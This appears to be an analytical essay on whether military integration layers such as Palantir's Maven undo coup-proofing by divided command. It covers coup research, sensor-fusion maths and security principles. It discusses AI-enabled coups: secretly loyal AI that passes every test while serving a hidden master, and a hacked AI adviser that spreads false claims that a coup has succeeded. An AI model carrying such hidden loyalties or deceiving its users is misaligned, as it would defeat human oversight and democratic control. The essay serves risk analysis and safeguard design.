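# Data fusion and orchestration layers as the point where divided military AI functions rejoin

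## Why security functions are divided and what joins them

An integration layer is military software that combines data from many separate systems and coordinates what they do next. An officer can use a single screen to see satellite images, radar tracks, fuel stocks and the positions of friendly units, and to send tasks to a drone unit or a missile battery. The United States is building such software so that its commanders can act faster in war. Meanwhile, researchers who study how artificial intelligence (AI) could help someone seize power have proposed that governments divide military AI among several suppliers and commanders, so that nobody directs enough of it to overthrow the state. The two efforts may conflict, because if one platform connects all the parts, whoever controls it may control them too.

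Rulers were dividing their armed forces to guard against coups long before AI, and political scientists have studied how well it worked.

### Counterbalancing and coup-proofing

Scholars generally define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by civilian or military elites to overthrow a sitting executive, as the political scientist Erica De Bruin explained in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*. Arab states saw 55 coup attempts between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then took power there, and nobody removed him. Iraq also had a long record of coups when Saddam Hussein became president in 1979. Both men still ruled when Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, sought to explain how they and the Saudi royal family had stayed in power.

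Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, defined coup-proofing as "the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup". In all three countries he studied, the regime put relatives and members of trusted tribes or sects in the posts a plotter would need. It built a second armed force beside the regular one and ran several security agencies that watched the army and one another, each with its own line of communication to the leadership. It also encouraged professional skill in the regular military and funded all these measures.

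By Quinlivan's account, the second armed force has to be large enough, loyal enough and near enough to the capital to fight whatever units move on the government, but it does not have to be able to win a civil war. It should also report to the ruler through a chain of command outside the defence ministry. Saudi Arabia, for example, decided in the 1970s to station its regular army in military cities near the borders, and it placed the main garrisons of a separate National Guard between the army and the capital. The Guard recruited from tribes that had stood by the kingdom's founder during a revolt in 1929, while the army drew heavily on a different region. By the late 1990s the Guard had eight brigades and the regular army had nine.

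De Bruin calls building such rival forces counterbalancing. She told Hamilton College that the ruler divides the state's coercive power among competing organisations, and that the added ones report to the regime independently of the military chain of command. To test whether this works, she assembled a dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010 and presented it in *Mapping coercive institutions* (2021).

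De Bruin (2018) found in *Preventing Coups d’état* that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but does not reduce their number. It helps rulers survive mostly because some soldiers have an incentive to fight back. Officers in a presidential guard or a militarised police force develop interests of their own, and they can expect a new junta to demote them or disband their force. A rival explanation is that plotters fail because they cannot coordinate across forces whose leaders rarely meet. De Bruin closely examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that the threat of resistance mattered much more, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of her 2020 book.

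Creating a new force to balance the others raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. In Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah asked parliament to approve a militia, officially to support Rhodesian independence. The militia would also have been a counterweight to the army and separate from it, according to The Page 99 Test's *Erica De Bruin's How to Prevent Coups* (2020). Rumours spread that he meant to enlarge his presidential guard again, and the army overthrew him in 1966. Across countries, De Bruin found the added risk for new popular militias and new intelligence services, but no significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police. Rival forces also make a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. De Bruin's *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* (2016) finds that about a quarter of civil wars begin with a split in the security forces after a failed coup.

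Some of this is unsettled. A ruler who already fears a coup is more likely both to create a new force and to face an attempt, and De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot use her data to rule this out as the explanation for the attempts that follow. Other researchers get different results with different measures. Jin notes in *Coup-proofing* that one earlier study found no significant link between the number of effective ground forces and either coup attempts or their outcomes, although it did find that paramilitary forces reduced both. Another found that the likelihood of a coup rises again when there are more than two equally strong military organisations.

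A larger difficulty in applying this research to AI is that counterbalancing protects a ruler from his officers. It divides the army from the guard, but both still answer to the ruler, who gains more control over them. De Bruin wrote in *6+1 Questions* (2021) that her book covers traditional military coups, not cases in which a leader already in office seizes further power, and that it concerns countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has. The evidence is therefore relevant to a general who wants to take over, but it has little bearing on a president who wants to do so and none on a company that sells software to both.

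### Soldiers who cannot refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (Forethought, April 2025), takes up those other cases. Its argument starts from the number of people needed to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out his orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. The possibility of refusal almost completely prevents military coups in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their fellow soldiers to be loyal too.

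Fully autonomous weapons would remove the barrier. If drones and robots can do everything a soldier does and are built to obey one person, that person needs nobody else's agreement. Davidson said in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that existing law might well allow robots that follow only the commander-in-chief's orders. The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and cyber attack, and machines that can physically replace soldiers. Those who made it considered both far beyond the systems of 2025. They did not assume that a whole army would be automated, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups.

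Automation also weakens the mechanism De Bruin found behind counterbalancing. A presidential guard resists because its members could lose their careers, and perhaps their lives, under a new regime. A drone squadron has no such stake unless its designers build in an equivalent. Two rival AI forces would check each other only if their commanders or their built-in rules made them resist an unlawful order.

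Forethought proposes several rules to fill this gap. The most direct is that no single individual should be able to control enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and the authors describe two ways to arrange it:

- Different weapons report to different people. Junior officers each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general can reach a large number of them only by going through human subordinates.
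- Many people approve the orders of a large group. The weapons can act together, but an order takes effect only after several officials have agreed to it. A bigger change of objective could need more of them, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order.

The paper also proposes a "balance of production", in which the state buys autonomous military systems from several companies so that one company's sabotage is not enough for a coup. This is meant to protect against secret loyalties, where a developer could train an AI system to pass every test and still serve a hidden master once the military has deployed it.

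They want several AI projects as well as several manufacturers. Having several suppliers provides no check if all of them rely on AI from a single project, because that project could subvert everything they make. A government could sign contracts with five drone manufacturers and in effect have one supplier, if the same company's model designed or flies all five drones. The danger exists even if the developer is loyal, because AI systems from one dominant project might reuse the same software across most of the weapons they design, and an attacker who found a few flaws in it could take over or disable most of the weapons.

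Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might succeed with a secretly loyal tenth of the forces if the other nine tenths did nothing in a constitutional crisis. He draws on research into how coups succeed, which stresses what each unit expects the others to do. If he is right, dividing contracts equally among ten suppliers would still leave each with a large enough share, so the safeguard would also have to ensure that the remaining forces act. The paper describes its rules as preliminary and likely to be hard to design, partly because cautious rules could make a military much less efficient.

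### Dividing by force and dividing by function

Proposals of this kind can lead to two quite different arrangements, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Division by force keeps several complete forces under different commanders so that each can resist the others. The Saudi National Guard, for example, had its own troops, bases and chain of command, and could fight the regular army without relying on it for anything. An AI version would be two drone brigades from different manufacturers, each with its own sensors, ammunition and commander.

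Division by function gives surveillance, targeting, logistics and weapons to different systems, so that using force requires all of them. Quinlivan mentions a small case that comes close, in which Saudi Arabia commonly restricted the fuel for its air force's training flights. This limited how far the aircraft could go, so their pilots could do little against a distant palace. In an AI version, one company's software would watch the ground, a second's would propose targets, a third's would move fuel and ammunition, and a fourth's would fly the drones.

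Division by force and division by function fail in different ways. Under division by force, a disloyal commander can attack immediately with the forces he has, and safety depends on somebody else fighting him. Under division by function, he cannot attack alone because he lacks most of what he needs, but each part can also halt the whole force. Nearly all the historical evidence concerns division by force. The guards, militias and police units De Bruin studied are armed organisations that can act alone, so her finding that rival forces defeat coups cannot be applied to a military whose surveillance and weapons merely come from different vendors.

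A rule that the state must use several suppliers lets it divide the work either by force, with each company equipping complete units, or by function, with one company selling all the surveillance and another all the drones. If the state divides by function, somebody has to rejoin those functions before the military can fight at all.

### What joins the functions

An integration layer does both data fusion and orchestration. Data fusion means combining reports from several sensors or databases into one estimate or picture. For example, a radar may register a moving object, a drone camera may show a truck, and an intercepted radio signal may come from the same stretch of road. Fusion combines the three reports into one record of a vehicle and its position. Orchestration means assigning tasks to sensors, AI models, units and weapons, and passing results between them. Once the vehicle is on the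 map, orchestration sends a second drone for a closer look, uses a model to find which units are in range, and forwards the answer to one of them. Software that only fuses data gives an officer a better map, while an integration layer also carries instructions back to the systems that supplied the data.

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, is the Pentagon's concept for connecting sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services and with allies, on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. It is the largest effort to connect military systems in this way for which there is a detailed public audit. That audit, *Defense Command and Control* (2025) by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, describes CJADC2 as a guide for investment in many systems rather than a system itself. The Pentagon set out the goals in 2019 and added "Combined" to the name in 2023 to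 mark the inclusion of partner countries. It began the effort because most units could not get enough data to find and strike large numbers of targets quickly, and because the services kept developing their own systems with too little thought for sharing data. In a typical operations centre, analysts received data from several systems on several displays and typed it by hand into another, which officials call "swivel chair" analysis. CJADC2 is supposed to replace this with data that is already joined. The Pentagon asked for more than $1.4 billion for the work in its 2025 budget, but in April 2025 GAO found that it still had no framework for guiding the spending or measuring progress, and that overly restrictive classification was holding back data sharing.

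The separate systems that GAO describes came from decades of buying each weapon for its own performance, not from any plan to prevent coups. They made the military slow, but they also put a person between one system and the next, retyping data, who could notice something odd, ask about it, or stop. CJADC2 removes some of those people for good military reasons. Davidson and his co-authors say free countries have relied on the possibility that people like these would refuse to go along.

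Palantir's Maven Smart System, on which the Pentagon is basing much of CJADC2, brings surveillance, targeting, logistics and weapons together in one place. Suppose a government follows the 2025 proposals, buys those functions from different companies and puts different officers in charge of them, then connects them all through a layer of this kind. One view is that whoever controls the layer regains the unified control that the division took away. Another is that the authority to use force stays with people and rules outside the software, whatever the software connects. A third is that engineers can join the data without joining control if they design the layer to do so. Which view is right may also depend on whether the controller is the supplier that writes the software, the officer or administrator who runs it, or the head of government who can give orders to both.

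## How the integration layer works, from sensor report to strike order

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to run AI over drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a company that sells software for combining and analysing data, soon took over the work. The Maven Smart System grew out of that project. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, is the fullest public description of the system. It draws on unpublished Palantir documents, official demonstrations and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

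Suppose an enemy missile launcher has parked beside a road, and American officers want to find it, confirm what it is and hit it before it drives away.

### Taking in the data

At first, information about the launcher is scattered across different systems. A drone has filmed the road, a radar satellite has passed overhead, and a listening post has picked up a radio signal. Many of these sensors have their own data formats, and before Maven, analysts sometimes worked from paper printouts collected from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that staff spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

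In 2024, Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number had since grown significantly. Not all of these sources are sensors. Maven also cross-references military databases with open sources, which might include social media posts that hint at where enemy troops are, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026).

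The platform then uses an ontology, a set of categories, relations and thresholds, to turn pixels and rows of numbers into things that officers recognise. It categorises a patch of pixels as a "launcher", with a position, a time and a level of confidence, and relates the launcher to the enemy unit that owns it. If the launcher crosses a threshold, for instance by coming within 50 kilometres of friendly troops, the platform labels it a "threat".

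The ontology classifies friendly forces in the same way. Suppose it counts a missile battery as a "ready unit" if it has at least four missiles, and an administrator raises the minimum to six. Batteries with four or five missiles then drop off the list of available weapons, although the batteries themselves haven't changed. The officer at the map sees a shorter list and may never learn of the rule.

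### Finding the launcher

Computer-vision models search the imagery for objects they were trained to recognise. When a model detects the launcher, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen.

The models come from many companies. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin as simulations and end with live fire. At least 21 software and AI companies took part, and her interviewees suggested there might have been as many as 70. A contractor, ECS Federal, brought companies in and dropped them as the work required. Maven's algorithms, at least, already come from something like the variety of suppliers that Forethought recommends, and their outputs all meet on one platform.

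A detection model normally gives each object a score, and the software draws a box only when the score passes a cut-off. Analysts can reject a wrong box, but they are much less likely to notice a missing one. If the model misses the launcher, probably nobody will look at that stretch of road, because there is far too much imagery to check. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its images.

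### Combining two reports

Now suppose two sensors have found the launcher and disagree about where it is. Measured along the road from a bridge, the radar satellite puts it at 0 m and the drone puts it at 100 m. The satellite's reading has a standard deviation of 100 m and the drone's has one of 50 m. (The standard deviation is a measure of typical error. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of readings fall within one standard deviation of the truth.)

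The textbook way to combine them is inverse-variance weighting. Each estimate gets a weight equal to one divided by the square of its standard deviation, so the more precise sensor counts for more:

- Satellite: 1 ÷ 100² = 0.0001
- Drone: 1 ÷ 50² = 0.0004
- Combined position: (0.0001 × 0 + 0.0004 × 100) ÷ 0.0005 = 80 m
- Combined standard deviation: √(1 ÷ 0.0005) ≈ 45 m

The drone's reading gets four times as much weight as the satellite's. Militaries fuse data because the combined estimate is more precise than either reading alone.

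The calculation assumes that both reports concern the same object and that their errors are independent. The two reported positions here are 100 m apart. When sensors this imprecise observe the same object, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of about 112 m, so a single launcher is a reasonable guess. If both sensors were ten times as precise, the same gap would almost certainly mean two vehicles. The errors are not independent if one drone reading reaches the layer twice by different routes. If the software treats the copies as separate reports, it will show a standard deviation of 35 m when the true figure is still 50 m.

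The integration layer stores the weights, where neither the drone's crew nor the satellite's operators can see them. If an administrator or a faulty update changes the drone's listed deviation from 50 m to 200 m, the same two readings give a position of 20 m, with a deviation of about 89 m. The launcher then moves 60 m on everyone's map, although neither sensor has reported anything new. The drone's crew still see it at 100 m on their own screen, so they could catch the error, but only if they also see the fused map or somebody asks them. Working systems use more elaborate calculations, such as the Kalman filter, which tracks moving objects, but these also need a figure for how far to trust each sensor.

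### Confirming the target

An analyst then looks at the box and accepts or rejects the label. CSIS writes that Maven makes this validation quick and can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Defense One is much less sure because of what happened at Minab.

Early in the 2026 war with Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 175 people. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door. The Iranians fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school remained listed as a target. Defense One concludes that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check it.

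The findings do not fully support that conclusion. They show that an old record passed every later check, which can also happen when targeting is slower. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States blamed outdated maps. But Minab does show how a check can fail when it uses the same data as the thing it is checking. An analyst who looks for a wrongly listed building on the target list will find it there. Finding the mistake required comparing the list with an independent source, such as recent imagery of the fence.

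For planned strikes, several offices normally handle a target before anyone fires. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, whose account Defense One follows, describes the sequence:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, and lists of places such as schools that nobody may strike.
3. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions.
4. A lawyer advises on the consequences.
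5. A planning staff turns the database into a war plan.
6. An operations staff writes the orders that go to air units.

Maven compresses at least some of these stages. The offices still exist, but more of them now work from the same records.

### Choosing the weapon

Once the analyst has confirmed the launcher, a recommendation algorithm in Maven proposes and ranks the weapons that could reach it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. This is simple with one target but gets harder with several.

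Suppose there are two launchers and two missile batteries, with these times to strike:

| | Launcher 1 | Launcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Battery A | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Battery B | 12 minutes | 30 minutes |

Each battery commander, looking only at his own times, would choose launcher 1, and nobody would fire at launcher 2. A headquarters that assigns launcher 1 to the fastest battery, A, and launcher 2 to B does a little better, with a total of 40 minutes. The best plan assigns launcher 2 to A and launcher 1 to B, for a total of 27 minutes. It destroys launcher 1 two minutes later but launcher 2 fifteen minutes sooner.

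Finding that plan requires both A's and B's times, four numbers in all. With ten batteries and ten launchers, it requires a hundred numbers, and there are more than 3.6 million possible pairings. A computer can solve a problem of that size almost instantly, but only if every unit's data reaches it. The best plan also gives A's commander a target that looks wrong to him, since he could hit the other launcher sooner. He has to trust that somebody with a wider view has a good reason.

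The best plan also depends on what the software minimises. Adding up the minutes treats both launchers as equally important. If a planner weights launcher 1 more than seven and a half times as heavily as launcher 2, the best plan assigns A to launcher 1 again. A person who can set those weights can redirect both batteries without giving either an order.

The Pentagon is building a separate platform for this problem, the Joint Fires Network ("fires" is the military's word for artillery, missiles and other weapons used at a distance). In Breaking Defense's *'Who should shoot who?'* (2024), Thomas Browning, the official then overseeing its development, said that even a commander with a perfect picture of the battle still has to decide which unit should shoot which target. He did not expect a headquarters to press a fire button 5,000 times. He also did not want units to all go after the same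 target, like children chasing the ball in soccer, as the two battery commanders above do.

Software does not always match weapons to targets correctly. In 2025, at an experimental operations centre at Nellis in Nevada, the Air Force tested AI tools for choosing the best available weapon against an identified target. Major General Bob Claude, who led the team behind the trial, says in Blumenstein's *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader* that some of the plans were workable and some were not. He expected more careful coding and testing to reduce the failures.

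### The order and the damage report

In Pentagon demonstrations, the user picks a weapon from the list, orders the strike and watches the result through the surveillance feeds without leaving Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections from one to another by hand.

A commander must approve a strike after the weapon is chosen and before it is fired. The version that Probasco studied sends a strike request up the chain of command until someone with the authority approves it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's student guide to targeting lists the commander's decision as a separate phase, after the analysis of which weapons would work. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A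 2026 study by CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Probasco works, opens with his statement.

The approved order can then go directly from one machine to another. In a 2020 test, Maven sent fire orders to a HIMARS, a truck that launches guided rockets, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. By 2023 it was generating fire missions during real operations in Qatar through AFATDS, the Army's standard artillery software. The launch can still depend on a crew after the order arrives, but a person no longer retypes the target's coordinates between systems.

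After the strike, analysts judge the damage from new imagery, and Maven can store their assessment. If the launcher is recorded as destroyed, it presumably comes off the list. If that record is wrong, officers will plan the next day believing the launcher is gone.

### Where language models and agents come in

The steps described so far could work without a large language model. Defense One notes that the parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage are older than such models, and it calls Anthropic's Claude an add-on. Palantir connects language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. The platform was using Claude when the Iran war began, although President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

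Accounts differ on how close the models get to choosing targets. Defense One, citing Joshi, reports that Claude helps synchronise the other modules and does not recommend targets directly. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. He also said they can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. Both men may be right, but a model that condenses thousands of detections into a few paragraphs strongly affects which ones an analyst thinks about, even if it never names a target.

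Agents can use other software as well as answer questions. In March 2026, Palantir described an agent that took detections fed into Maven from drone sensors and recommended next steps. In Palantir's 2023 demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield, received several possible plans and moved one of them forward in the same window. CSIS notes that this demonstration illustrated features Palantir had yet to build. In the public examples, agents make recommendations and a person gives the order.

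Another tool uses a language model to help manage the release of intelligence to allies and automatically sends out approved material, so the layer also affects what foreign partners see. A separate tool, Maven Logic, lets users build and release their own functions without writing code, so Palantir's engineers are not the only people who can change what happens to data inside Maven. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026) reports that the Army is preparing a course in such tools at Fort Leavenworth.

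### From targeting to logistics and budgets

Maven started as a bridge between intelligence and operations, but in 2026 the Pentagon began to connect much more to it. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that Stanley plans to add the readiness and location of forces, supply chains, budgets, and modelling and simulation. The Iran war had shown that planners needed a better view of their munitions over the next 90 days. Stanley said Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Maven is meant to automate the tasks of systems such as the Command Post Computing Environment, an Army program for running a headquarters.

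Progress on logistics looks slower than on targeting. Stanley said in September 2026 that the department was very good at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains all the way back to the factory. CSET examined how software like Maven could help resupply artillery units with ammunition and support the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions. It found that part of the difficulty was that much of the data sat with individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that only one unit used, and that writing the software was not the main obstacle in either case.

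Logistics matters to the argument about coups because withholding supplies can hold a force back. Saudi Arabia, for example, limited its air force by restricting fuel for training flights. The people who control the fuel keep this power if Maven only shows how much there is, but lose it if a user can also send fuel from one unit to another through Maven and the depots act on the instruction automatically. The plans described so far are mostly for viewing stocks and forecasting needs.

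### How large Maven has become

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. It had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). All the US combatant commands use it. These headquarters run operations in a region or a field such as space. The Marine Corps opened it to authorised personnel across its commands on 1 October. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Corps's instructions, which describe a government-owned, contractor-operated platform that supports "all Joint functions".

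The budget is growing even faster. The Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million in fiscal 2025 on the programme that pays for Maven licences and related command software, and about $240 million in 2026. For 2027 it has asked Congress for more than $2 billion, of which more than $1.5 billion would widen access to Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*. It expects to ask for more than $1.9 billion in each of the next four years. CSIS puts the 2027 figure at $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network together. The stated aim in the budget documents is to put command software "onto a single pane of glass".

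The war with Iran was the first large test. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures do not isolate the software's contribution, because the first day's total depended partly on target lists that planners had prepared beforehand and on the number of aircraft and missiles within range. Scarlet Dragon allows a cleaner comparison, since about 20 people there matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

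### Two other platforms

Besides Maven, the US military has another integration layer, the Joint Fires Network, which works across a whole theatre of war. Admiral John Aquilino, then head of Indo-Pacific Command, pressed for it in 2023 because he might have to fight China over Taiwan within a few years. Blumenstein (2026) explains in *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* that the network puts fires tasks into a common data layer made up of objects, so that every service sees the same picture. An Air Force-led office has run it since October 2025, with a Navy deputy and staff from the other services.

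The Joint Fires Network is meant to let senior decision makers allocate weapons across the services and partner organisations, according to HigherGov's *Joint Fires Network (JFN)*, a summary of the Pentagon's budget papers. After a first operations centre at Indo-Pacific Command, the Pentagon plans to connect Cyber Command, Space Command, Strategic Command and European Command. AFCEA's *Initial Joint Fires Network To Be Ready Next Month* reported that officials expected a decentralised architecture and automated fire control, so the design may be less centralised than the budget summary suggests. The Air Force also says that tactical commanders will keep as much flexibility as possible, with or without their own network node.

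Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is for the Army's divisions. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* lists its four layers as transport, integration, data and application. The Army's "integration layer" is only one of these, but in the broader sense that also covers Maven, NGC2 as a whole is an integration layer. The transport layer carries messages between units, and the applications are the programs soldiers use. The data layer lets those applications work from the same information.

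The Army tried two versions of the data layer. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, led a team that built one from scratch for the 4th Infantry Division. Lockheed Martin led another team, which started from an existing network and developed a different design for the 25th Infantry Division. In June 2026 the Army chose a single baseline for the data layer and put Anduril in charge of it. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Anduril's Lattice software and Palantir's Foundry will move data between front-line devices and the cloud, and a smaller company, Raft, will supply the registries and the tools for converting data.

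Lockheed Martin still assembles the whole system for the 25th Division, and each division can still choose its own applications and hardware. The Army has therefore moved to one central design while keeping several suppliers for the parts around it. It has been modelling a plan to equip all its divisions within five years, but the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told senators that it should take two or three. Munoz reports in *Pentagon budget 2027* that the Army asked for $3.7 billion for NGC2 and a related communications programme for fiscal 2027.

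The Pentagon does not plan to put everything into Maven. The *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists a separate War Data Platform as the department's data integration layer and Maven as the decision-making system for CJADC2. The same office supports both. It was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until November 2026, when it became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

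### Four powers a layer can hold

To say that a platform "connects" surveillance, logistics and weapons leaves open how much it can do to each of them. It helps to separate four powers, in rising order:

- **Read:** the layer receives a function's data. It can see how much fuel a depot holds.
- **Shape:** the layer changes the information that people or machines in that function work from. It can move the launcher 60 m on the map that a missile battery uses.
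- **Task:** the layer gives the function work. It can send the battery a fire mission.
- **Authorise:** the layer approves the use of force. The battery may fire because the software has said yes.

A layer can have different powers over different functions. The table below gives the highest power that public descriptions support in each case.

| Function | Maven | Joint Fires Network | NGC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
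| Surveillance | Shape | Read | Read |
| Targeting | Task | Shape | Shape |
| Logistics | Read, still expanding | Not described | Not described |
| Weapons | Task | Task | Task, in exercises |

Maven shapes surveillance by using models to mark the imagery that analysts review. It tasks the people who do targeting by passing work from analysts to decision makers to firing units, and it tasks weapons by sending fire missions. The Air Force says the Joint Fires Network provides "true machine-to-machine targeting and fire control", which amounts to tasking weapons. There is less evidence for NGC2. In a February 2026 exercise, soldiers of the 25th Division received a fire mission while trying out the new systems. In May the division linked sensors, fires systems and airspace management across Hawaii, the Philippines and the continental United States.

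These entries are a minimum. The Joint Fires Network runs inside a Special Access Program, which is more secret than ordinary classified work. The Pentagon also declined to tell DefenseScoop more about the "AI-Enabled Headquarters" initiative that the extra Maven money would support. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts called on the AI office to publish as much as it used to after it changed its name and website.

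The word "authorise" does not appear in the table. Defense One reports that Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets, and none of the public accounts of the three platforms describes software that approves a strike by itself. Maven does, however, send the approval request to a commander and return the answer, and it adjusts what each user can see and do according to role and clearance. A battery commander who receives a mission this way has to trust that the attached approval came from someone with the authority to give it.

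## The view that control of the layer restores unified control

A battery commander who fires on an approval that reached him through Maven is trusting the software to have carried it faithfully. A depot that sent fuel because the layer requested it would be doing the same. The view that whoever controls the layer regains unified control starts from this trust. It has four steps:

1. Using military force takes several functions. Somebody has to watch, choose targets, move supplies and fire.
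2. If different people hold those functions, each can stop the whole by refusing, so a plotter has to win over all of them.
3. The functions now take their data, and more and more of their tasks, from one integration layer.
4. Whoever controls the layer can therefore use the functions together without winning over the people who hold them.

Published work supports the first three steps. The fourth is an inference, and nobody seems to have argued it in full for military command software, although several writers come close.

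### Support for each step

The idea that using force requires several functions is close to official doctrine. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's strategy for joint command and control has three pillars: sense, make sense and act. But the doctrine is about war against an enemy who hides and moves. Coup plotters in a capital already know where the parliament and the television station are, and their troops may be carrying all the ammunition they need. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups where they could keep other forces from intervening. The people who run surveillance or logistics may therefore be much less able to block a coup than a war. Their cooperation matters more in the months afterwards, when a new regime has to find its opponents and supply troops in every city.

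The idea of a shared veto comes from proposals like Forethought's, which divide authority over weapons and split contracts among suppliers. Extending these proposals to satellites and fuel depots is a further step, and it works only if the force cannot do without the function each provides. A drone with a good camera, for example, may not need the satellite.

There is plenty of evidence that the functions are coming together on one layer. Unpublished Palantir documents quoted by CSIS say Maven's interfaces share a "live, synchronized view of the Battlespace". Defense One reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference that the goal was a "golden thread" of data running from sensors through analysis to decisions and action. So far, data has come together more than tasks have, especially in logistics.

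A scenario in Forethought's paper comes closest to this conclusion. A military gets AI advisers from several suppliers, but most personnel end up using the same one because it is better than the rest. A few senior officers who want to overthrow the government hack into it and make it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already a fact. Nobody in the military seriously resists. The adviser has no command authority, but the plotters succeed because so many people in a divided military consult it, even though nobody decided to centralise.

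Other writers support parts of the conclusion. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, writes that military competition increasingly centres on control of the "decision-space itself", but she is not writing about coups. Coenen and Pfeffer (2026), in *It’s the Oligarchy, Stupid!*, are more worried about the supplier. Using Palantir as their main case, they argue that algorithmic power now serves the anti-democratic project of a new technology oligarchy. Even if they are right about what the owners want, their argument does not establish whether the software would let the owners command anything.

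German constitutional law has dealt with a related worry for years. The police in Germany can use force but generally work in the open under detailed rules, while the intelligence services work in secret under looser rules and may only gather information. The constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2013), considered a counter-terrorism database that both could use, and held that the constitution requires the two kinds of data to stay separate in principle. It accepted the database's general structure because agencies used it essentially to request information from one another, and could act directly on its contents only in acute and exceptional emergencies. In *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020), the court found that data-mining interferes with people's rights more seriously than joint use of the database alone.

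Although the judges were protecting privacy rather than preventing coups, they recognised that joined data can weaken a division between agencies that remain separate on paper, and their limits depended on what each agency could do with the data. Fahey and Fernandez (2026), in *The Structural Law of Data*, make a broader argument about the United States. They treat data as a material form of power, which the Constitution helps to keep under popular control, and find the present rules for government data inadequate.

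None of this shows that controlling a shared layer gives unified control. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) quotes a definition of command and control as the "process and means for the exercise of authority" over assigned forces. An integration layer supplies much of the means, but whoever controls the layer gains unified control only if the people and machines on the receiving end treat whatever comes through it as properly authorised.

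### Principles from computer security

Computer scientists faced a similar problem when many people began to share one machine. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting information on shared machines. One is separation of privilege, which requires two keys to open a lock and gives them to different people or organisations, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The paper's examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

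Division by function applies the two-key principle to a whole military. The protection is lost if one system stores both keys or can send a message that both locks accept, because whoever controls that system can then act alone. The Pentagon's joint command strategy also includes integrating nuclear command, control and communications, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Integration would not necessarily reduce the number of people needed for a launch, but designers have to keep the two keys separate on purpose.

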